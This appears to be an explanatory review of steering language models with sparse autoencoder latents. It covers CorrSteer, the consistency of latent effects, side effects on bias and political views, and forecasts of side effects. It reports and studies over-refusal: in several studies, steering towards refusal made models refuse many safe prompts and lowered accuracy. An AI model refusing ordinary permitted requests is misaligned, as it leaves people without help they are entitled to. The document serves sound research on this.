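Wang and colleagues' own method doesn't use a list of tokens, so it can detect effects that the logit lens misses. Its average scores on the three models were 0.328, 0.399 and 0.289, each higher than the average for the output score. They report an average improvement of 52.5% over the output score, but these averages imply about 30%. A large change in confidence doesn't show that the latent promotes the concept on its label.

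### Latents that are active while the model answers

In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) select latents by their activity on generated tokens instead of prompt tokens. They have the model answer a set of questions, record each latent's highest activation during each answer, and correlate this with whether the answer was correct. They then take the latent with the strongest positive correlation in each layer.

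The steering strength for each latent is its average activation on correct answers, which keeps the push much closer to its natural range than the clamping demonstrations did. The method adds all the chosen decoder directions at once, beginning at the last token of the prompt. One variant uses only the single best latent in the whole network. Another tests the selected latents by steering with them and keeps only those that improve on the unsteered model. These are the average results for Gemma 2 2B:

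| Test | Unsteered | Single best latent | One latent per layer | One per layer, keeping those that help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 52.2% | 53.0% | 55.5% | 54.7% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions (social bias) | 59.5% | 62.4% | 62.1% | 66.0% |
| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 46.6% | 46.6% | 73.8% | 66.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 54.4% | 53.6% | 40.3% | 53.1% |

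Testing the latents (last column) helped on BBQ and prevented most of the damage on GSM8K, but gave lower scores on MMLU and HarmBench. It should in principle give the best scores, because a latent can correlate with success without causing it. The HarmBench results are uncertain because that test has only 108 requests, and the score in the last column had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between runs.

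As a control, Cho and colleagues replaced the chosen latents with random ones, and MMLU accuracy fell to 6.3%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, as the web page for *CorrSteer* (2025) acknowledges, although Cho and colleagues describe the result as comparable to chance. The random latents must therefore have stopped the model from giving valid answers most of the time. The control shows that the choice of latents matters, but not that the chosen ones help the model use its knowledge.

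Much of the MMLU gain could come from the answer's format. In one run, forcing the unsteered model to answer A, B, C or D raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 55.4%, while steering raised it to 56.3%. To address this, Cho and colleagues left out all latents whose labels concerned punctuation, code or other formatting. Steering with the remaining latents, which were labelled with subjects such as medicine and chemistry, kept 89% of the average gain. But a latent that fires on chemistry could still make the model more likely to answer with a single letter.

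They also took the set of latents chosen for refusing harmful requests and varied the strength of all of them together. The safe prompts came from XSTest, which contains harmless questions that sound dangerous.

| Strength, relative to the default | Harmful requests refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
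| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

Steering at the default strength raised the refusal rate by 14 percentage points on harmful requests and by almost 20 points on safe ones. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that steering preserved the model's ability to tell them apart. Between 1.5 and 2 times the default strength, refusals fell sharply while MMLU accuracy barely changed, so a test of general knowledge would not have revealed the drop.

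On MMLU itself, steering and fine-tuning had almost the same accuracy, but 21% of the answers that steering changed became wrong, compared with 41% of those that fine-tuning changed.

Ranking latents by activation can also miss useful ones when the SAE has split a concept into several similar latents. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tried to recover these by adding latents whose decoder directions were similar to those of the top-ranked latents, giving less weight to the less similar ones. They tested four ranking methods on three tasks in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B, and the average success rate rose in all 24 comparisons, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points. The gains are mostly small, but they are what one would expect if latents with similar decoder directions have similar effects on the output.

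### What to measure before steering

A user should first test how well a plain instruction works on prompts like those the model will receive. If it works well enough, steering may be unnecessary. A second useful comparison is with steering in a random direction. *SAEScientist-Bench* includes this control and counts only the improvement over the unsteered model or the randomly steered one, whichever expresses the concept more.

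Starting with several candidate latents is also better than starting with the one whose label fits best. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, AI agents searched Gemma 2 9B for latents that matched 20 concepts, and could measure activations but not steer. The Kimi K3 agent's latents were almost as good as the experts' at distinguishing text about the concept from other text, scoring 92.9 out of 100 against 98.9. For steering, they scored 30.3 against 57.8. This gap shows that a good detection score doesn't guarantee good steering, although the experts had some advantage because at least one of their latents came from a public collection of steering presets.

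The output score or a gradient estimate can narrow the candidates, particularly in middle layers. The user should then amplify each remaining latent on a few realistic prompts and check which tokens become more likely. This would show, for example, that the "contact" latent promotes "lenses". A low output score is a weaker reason to reject a latent meant to produce a tone or persona, because a short list of tokens may not capture that effect.

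Each candidate latent needs its own range of strengths, starting near its natural activation. Each strength also needs enough replies. If one reply in five succeeds at the best strength, a test with five replies will show no successes about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). With 20 replies, this happens about 1% of the time. The final score should come from prompts that weren't used to choose the latent or its strength.

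It is better to score each reply for the concept, the instruction and fluency, and count the replies that are acceptable on all three, than to average each score separately. The averages can look acceptable even when no single reply is acceptable on all three. If a project covers many concepts, the count should include every concept on the original list, because filtering the latents can raise the average just by removing the difficult concepts.

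## Does steering one latent work the same way everywhere, and what else does it change?

In the models researchers have tested, a latent's effect on the output usually depends on the context, and steering with it often changes behaviour that its label doesn't describe. Researchers can roughly predict some of these side effects before steering, but the best predictor differs from model to model.

### Removing the same latent in many contexts

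A latent has one decoder direction, so removing it always moves the residual stream along the same line. Later layers combine that change with the rest of the context, so the effect on the logits may vary between prompts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues measured this variation in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They used Gemma 2 2B and three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 latents, on the residual stream after layer 12.

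For each latent, they took up to 64 contexts in which it was active. In each context $c$, they ran the model once with the SAE's reconstruction and once with the same reconstruction minus the latent. The difference between the two sets of logits is $\Delta_c$. Neither run includes the reconstruction error, so the difference comes only from the latent. They then averaged the cosine similarity of these changes over all pairs of the $n$ contexts:

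$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{c \neq c'} \cos(\Delta_c, \Delta_{c'})$$

$C$ is 1 if removing the latent always changes the logits in the same proportions, and close to 0 if the changes in different contexts are unrelated. The size of the changes doesn't affect $C$. A latent counts as having a single consistent direction if its $C$ is at least 0.80. Below that, the method tests for looser patterns, such as changes that lie along one line but sometimes point in opposite directions, or changes that stay within a few dimensions.

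### Value-like and pointer-like latents

Hoang and colleagues expected a latent's consistency across prompts to depend on its function. A value-like latent is tied to a fixed piece of information. For example, a latent for Paris could be relevant to a question about the capital of France, a list of European cities or a comparison of tourist destinations, and might favour similar words in all of them. A pointer-like latent supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains. A latent that helps the model copy a word, for instance, has to contribute to "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

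They found value-like latents by using RAVEL, the causal editing test that Korznikov and colleagues also used, and taking the latents that its training procedure selected for changing a city's country.

To find pointer-like latents, they used four tasks whose answers depend on the prompt. The model had to copy the word that followed a random sequence earlier in the prompt, apply labels that the prompt had assigned to arbitrary words, complete rules about invented categories, or translate a word after seeing some examples. Translation is a mixed case, because the model also needs to know the vocabulary. They kept the latents that were active just before the answer in at least 90% of examples and that met a similar requirement for consistency across prompt templates.

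A latent could meet this requirement without contributing to the answer, so they removed all the selected latents for a task together. As a control, they removed 20 other sets of the same size, made up of latents with similar activation frequency and strength. These are the results for the TopK SAE, using only examples that the unmodified model answered correctly:

| Task | Latents removed | Accuracy without them | Average accuracy without the control latents |
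|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Applying labels | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Completing rules | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translation | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

The selected latents mattered more than the average control set for every task and SAE, although the smallest drop, for copying with a ReLU SAE, was only 4.3 percentage points. Small groups of latents therefore contribute a lot to some of these tasks, but the experiment doesn't show whether any one latent contributes in the same way each time.

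### Few latents have a consistent direction

Hoang and colleagues tested the latents individually and found that almost none had a single consistent direction. The table leaves out value-like latents with fewer than eight usable contexts. The Matryoshka SAE is a BatchTopK SAE trained so that its first latents also work on their own as a smaller SAE.

| Latents | Tested | Single direction | Another simple pattern | Diffuse | No label |
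|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 | 74 | 159 |
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,090 | 1,860 | 4,760 |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 435 | 277 | 441 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 533 | 452 | 759 |

As expected, value-like latents were much more likely than pointer-like ones to show some simple pattern. But the pattern usually spanned several dimensions, so steering in one direction would capture only part of the latent's effect. Value-like latents were no more likely to have a single direction, at about 0.2% against 1.3% for pointer-like ones. The pointer-like figure is very uncertain because it comes from only three of 239 cases, and those 239 count a latent once for each task that selected it.

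The "value-like" group is also loosely defined. With the ReLU SAE, the training procedure originally selected 12,900 latents, about a fifth of the SAE's total. They can't all represent countries, and many may have little to do with the facts the test edits.

Two-thirds of the pointer-like latents and more than half of the value-like ones got no label because they fitted none of the patterns the method looks for. They also failed the test for a single direction, so leaving them unlabelled doesn't lower the small counts in that column. But they don't necessarily have diffuse effects, and some may have come fairly close to the threshold. If a latent had a $C$ of 0.5, the similarity between its effect in each context and its average effect would be about $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.7$, which might be consistent enough for many uses.

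The measure also gives equal weight to every token in Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000. Suppose that removing a latent always lowers the logit of "France" by 2 and also shifts every other logit at random by about 0.01. None of the random shifts would matter individually, but together they would dominate the comparison. The similarity between two contexts would be about

$$\frac{2^2}{2^2 + 0.01^2 \times 256{,}000} = \frac{4}{29.6} \approx 0.14$$

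The latent would fail the test by a wide margin even though its effect on "France" was perfectly consistent. Repeating the analysis with only the tokens each latent affects most would show how often this happens.

A consistent effect on removal also doesn't guarantee successful steering, because the latent might be too weak to steer with. Steering usually adds far more of a latent than removal takes away, and such a large addition can overwhelm the rest of the context. A latent with inconsistent removal effects might therefore still make the model write about the same subject every time.

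### Adding the same latent in many contexts

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured how consistent a latent's steering effect is across passages. For 300 latents in each of four models, Duan added one unit of the latent's decoder direction at the last token of a Wikipedia passage and recorded the change in the logits. Some passages activated the latent strongly, some barely or not at all, and others were chosen at random.

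The consistency score is the average cosine similarity between the change in each context and the latent's average change, ignoring the sign. The table gives the averages for two groups of latents in each model, one that Duan expected to behave well and the other badly. The second column is calculated from the position of the edit.

| Model | Layers after the edit | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1 | 0.80–0.88 |
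| GPT-2 small | 4 | 0.54–0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | 0.17–0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 0.21–0.22 |

Hoang and colleagues' threshold corresponds to about 0.89 on this scale, since similarity with the average is roughly the square root of the similarity between pairs. The Pythia latents come close to it, while the Gemma and Llama latents are far below it. The low score for Gemma agrees with the removal experiment, which used the same model and layer.

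Effects were least consistent in the two models with the most layers left after the edit. The extra layers may be the cause, since each one can change the result depending on the context, but those two models are also the largest and have different types of SAE. Testing several layers of one model would separate these explanations. Adding one unit of the decoder direction is probably a much smaller change than most steering experiments make, so these scores may not apply to stronger steering.

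### Side effects on social bias and political views

Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) steered 29 latents in Claude 3 Sonnet and found side effects that the latents' labels didn't suggest, even at steering factors between −5 and 5. Turning up the latent for awareness of gender bias raised the gender bias score on the BBQ test by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although the latent doesn't necessarily fire on text about age.

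The political latents had similar side effects. Steering the latent for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by about 22 percentage points, more than five times as much as steering the immigration latent did.

Some of this may come from the model's own associations between political views, in which case a prompt should have similar side effects. Anthropic gave the unsteered model prompts that described a position on one issue and recorded its answers on both issues. The table compares pairs of these prompts with the anti-abortion latent.

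| Change | Effect on the same issue | Effect on the other issue |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-abortion latent, from −5 to 5 | +50 points | +22 points |
| Abortion prompt, from generally in favour of abortion rights to generally against abortion | +70 | +35 |
| Abortion prompt, from strongly in favour to strongly against | +55 | +8 |
| Immigration prompt, from generally in favour to cautious | +48 | +22 |
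| Immigration prompt, from strongly in favour to strongly against | +49 | +12 |

Anthropic calls prompting and steering with the latent similarly specific. That is fair for the moderate prompts, whose effect on the other issue was about half the size of the intended effect. For the strongly worded prompts, that fraction was between a seventh and a quarter, compared with more than two-fifths for the latent. The figures are noisy because Anthropic took only ten samples per question, and it tested only five prompts per issue. But prompting evidently also has side effects on related topics.

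A broad effect can also be useful. A latent for presenting multiple perspectives tended to reduce bias in all nine of BBQ's categories without lowering accuracy. At a steering factor of 5, it reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%. A latent for neutrality and impartiality also reduced bias in every category, but it slightly lowered accuracy.

Anthropic applied the steering to the question's tokens as well as the answer's, so some side effects may come from the model processing the question incorrectly. Steering only the answer's tokens would test this.

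### The cost of steering towards refusal

Refusal is a common target because developers want to make models safer without retraining them. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this with Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They identified latents that were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, then tested candidates from among them on other harmful requests. They clamped the most effective latent to values of 10 and 12, keeping the SAE's reconstruction error. They compared this with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering.

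| Measure | Unsteered | System prompt | Latent at 10 | Latent at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58% | 70% | 91% | 96% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6% | 18% | 41% | 68% |
| Successful multi-turn attacks | 56% | 29% | 43% | 33% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69% | 68% | 59% | 36% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83% | 84% | 70% | 36% |

The refusal figures come from the WildGuard dataset. At a value of 10, refusals rose by 35 percentage points on safe prompts and 32 on unsafe ones. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama later found a similar pattern with refusal latents in Gemma 2 2B. The system prompt prevented slightly more of the multi-turn attacks than steering the latent did at either value, with almost no loss of accuracy on the two general tests.

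O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's answers to these tests, so over-refusal doesn't explain the lower scores. On MMLU, the model picked option C much more often than any other. They also clamped a latent for Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection to safety, and accuracy fell by at least as much on some tests. The steered model also credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

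These results suggest that the loss comes from pushing the residual stream far from its usual state rather than from a conflict between safety and ability. Steering with a random vector of the same length would be a better test, since the philosophy latent might also disrupt the model in ways specific to it.

Llama 3.1 8B had the same problem as Phi-3. When O'Brien and colleagues steered it towards refusal, it refused 80% of the unsafe WildGuard prompts instead of 60%, but its MMLU accuracy fell from 68% to 59%.

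*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports a small test on a newer model, Gemma 3 12B. Each of the three latents that ranked highest on a set of reasoning problems was amplified separately. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, fell from 37.9% to 33.3% with one latent, 20.2% with another and 13.6% with the third. The last two scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that some answers were invalid, as with the random latents in *CorrSteer*. None of the latents improved the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition.

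An SAE that scores better on the usual quality measures may not be better for steering. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compared 13 Gemma Scope SAEs at the same layer. Neither sparsity nor reconstruction accuracy reliably predicted how much usefulness the model lost for a given gain in safety.

*REINS* (2026), which compares ways of making models refuse, describes editing a single latent as too small a change for a refusal signal that is spread across layers. If so, a single latent would have to be steered unusually strongly to produce refusals, which could explain some of the damage in Phi-3. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as potentially harmful. Most ordinary prompts would then be unaffected, but the model would still be worse at answering any safe prompts that the classifier flagged.

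### Side effects across many behaviours

Tests like MMLU only detect side effects on the abilities they measure. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured a much wider range of 67 behaviours, from conciseness to recognising harmful intent. They steered with difference-of-means directions instead of SAE latents, so their figures may not apply to SAE latents, though both methods add a single direction to the residual stream.

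The study used Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. It kept only the directions that reliably changed the intended behaviour, about 50 per model, and steered with each at five strengths that left the text readable. A language model scored every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

Steering towards one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 other behaviours on average, depending on the model. A typical significant change was 0.20–0.25 points over the whole range of steering strengths, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007. The side effects therefore depend on the direction and don't just come from disturbing the model.

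One pattern explained about 64% of the variance in side effects, while response length alone explained at most 19%. Steering tended to make replies either longer and more helpful in tone, with more explanation and initiative, or shorter and plainer. If steering with latents has the same tendency, a change in apparent helpfulness may be weak evidence about the latent's concept.

The effects between behaviours were often asymmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs like these.

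A low cosine similarity between a steering direction and the direction for another behaviour doesn't reliably mean that steering will have little effect on that behaviour, although a common safety check assumes it does. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects, and a direction's similarity to the refusal direction had no positive correlation with its effect on refusal. Cosine similarity is also the same whichever direction comes first, so it can't predict when two directions affect each other's behaviours with opposite signs.

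### Forecasting a change from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues replaced the cosine check with a forecast that treats the two behaviours differently. It needs only ordinary text that the model has generated without steering:

1. Train a probe $r_j$ to recognise behaviour $j$ from the residual stream a few layers after the edit.
2. Fit a linear map $W$ that predicts the residual stream at that later layer from its value at the edited layer.
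3. Pass the steering direction $v_i$ through the map and compare the result with the probe.

The predicted effect of steering towards behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ is

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

Swapping the behaviours gives $(W v_j) \cdot r_i$, which can have the opposite sign. Among the tenth of side effects predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right for 68–78%, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign.

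The forecast was worse at ranking side effects. Its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.27–0.39, counting only behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. Agreement between two halves of the measurements was 0.79–0.91, so measurement noise explains little of the shortfall. Replacing the map's prediction with the true change in the residual stream barely helped, which suggests that the probes are the main weakness. A probe that detects thoroughness in ordinary text may not measure it correctly from steered activations.

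In the formula, $v_i$ could be a latent's decoder direction instead of a difference-of-means direction, but Ong and colleagues didn't test this.

### Predicting which latents steer cleanly

Duan tried to predict side effects for latents directly. Besides consistency, Duan measured collateral spread, the number of latents in a later layer whose activation changes by more than 0.05 when the experimenter adds the steered latent. This is a proxy for side effects on behaviour. Some of the changes may be necessary for the intended effect, and others may never influence the text.

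The predictors take little compute and require no steering. They include how crowded the latent's decoder direction is (its average similarity to its nearest neighbours), how often the latent fires, which latents fire with it, and its logit footprint (the overall size of its direct effect on the logits). Duan fitted a linear model to some of the 300 latents and tested it on the rest. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured values, leaving out predictors based on activation strength. The consistency score in this table, unlike the one above, takes sign into account, so a latent scores lower if its effect is sometimes reversed.

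| Model | Consistency | Collateral spread | Strongest single predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | Crowding |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | Crowding for consistency, logit footprint for spread |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | Length of the encoder vector |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | Length of the decoder direction for consistency, logit footprint for spread |

In all four models, these predictions were better than ones based only on how often or how strongly a latent fires. But no single property worked best in every model, so a user would have to measure side effects for a few hundred latents in a new model before predicting the rest. Even that may not be enough for every measure, since the correlation in Gemma was only 0.03 when the consistency score ignored the sign.

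The correlations for collateral spread may be inflated by effect size. A latent with a larger overall effect pushes more later latents past a fixed threshold, and its logit footprint partly measures the size of that effect. Duan checked whether the predictions for consistency held after controlling for effect size, and they did in three of the models but not in Gemma.

In a more practical test that accounted for effect size in both measures, Duan used the linear model to rank latents that hadn't been used to fit it. Duan then used new passages to compare latents predicted to steer cleanly with latents predicted to steer badly, with 25 to 32 in each group. In this test, the consistency score ignored the sign, and collateral spread was the number of affected latents divided by the size of the change in the logits.

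| Model | Consistency, clean vs messy group | Collateral spread in the clean group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.61 vs 0.54 | 13% lower |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88 vs 0.80 | No significant difference |
| Gemma 2 2B | No significant difference | 4% lower |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No significant difference | 26% lower |

Only GPT-2 improved on both measures, and its result for collateral spread was not significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. The reduction in collateral spread in Llama is the most useful result, because it is fairly large and the two groups had almost equal effects on the logits. But when Duan repeated the Llama test with an SAE four times as wide, the clean group no longer had reliably lower collateral spread, so the benefit depends on the SAE as well as the model.

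### Predicting how strongly to steer

Side effects grow with steering strength, so it would help to know the lowest strength that works. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) looked for the lowest strength at which a latent raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. They compared that strength with the latent's average similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours, which is close to Duan's measure of crowding.

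Latents in crowded areas generally needed less steering strength. The rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. In the 2B model, it was −0.29 at layer 20 and −0.51 at layer 22, but disappeared at layer 24. In Llama 3.1 8B it was only about −0.2. These correlations are useful for deciding which latents to try first, but they don't give the strength each latent needs.

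Khan and colleagues attribute this to overlap between latents. Adding one latent's direction also adds a little of each similar latent's direction. If these neighbours also promote refusal, the combined effect reaches the threshold sooner. Consistent with this, the neighbours of easily steered latents were about three times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of hard-to-steer latents.

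The pattern did not hold in Qwen3 8B, where crowded latents were slightly more likely never to reach the threshold. Among the latents that did reach it, crowding made no difference. Khan and colleagues didn't steer in random directions, and all 300 latents they tested in Llama eventually raised the refusal rate, so some of the effect may come from steering strongly enough in any direction.

Crowding might also have a drawback, since it was the best predictor of greater collateral spread in GPT-2. But Duan measured that spread after adding the same amount of every latent, and a crowded latent may need less to work. Choosing between a crowded latent and an isolated one would require comparing their side effects at the lowest strength that works for each, which Khan and colleagues leave to future work.
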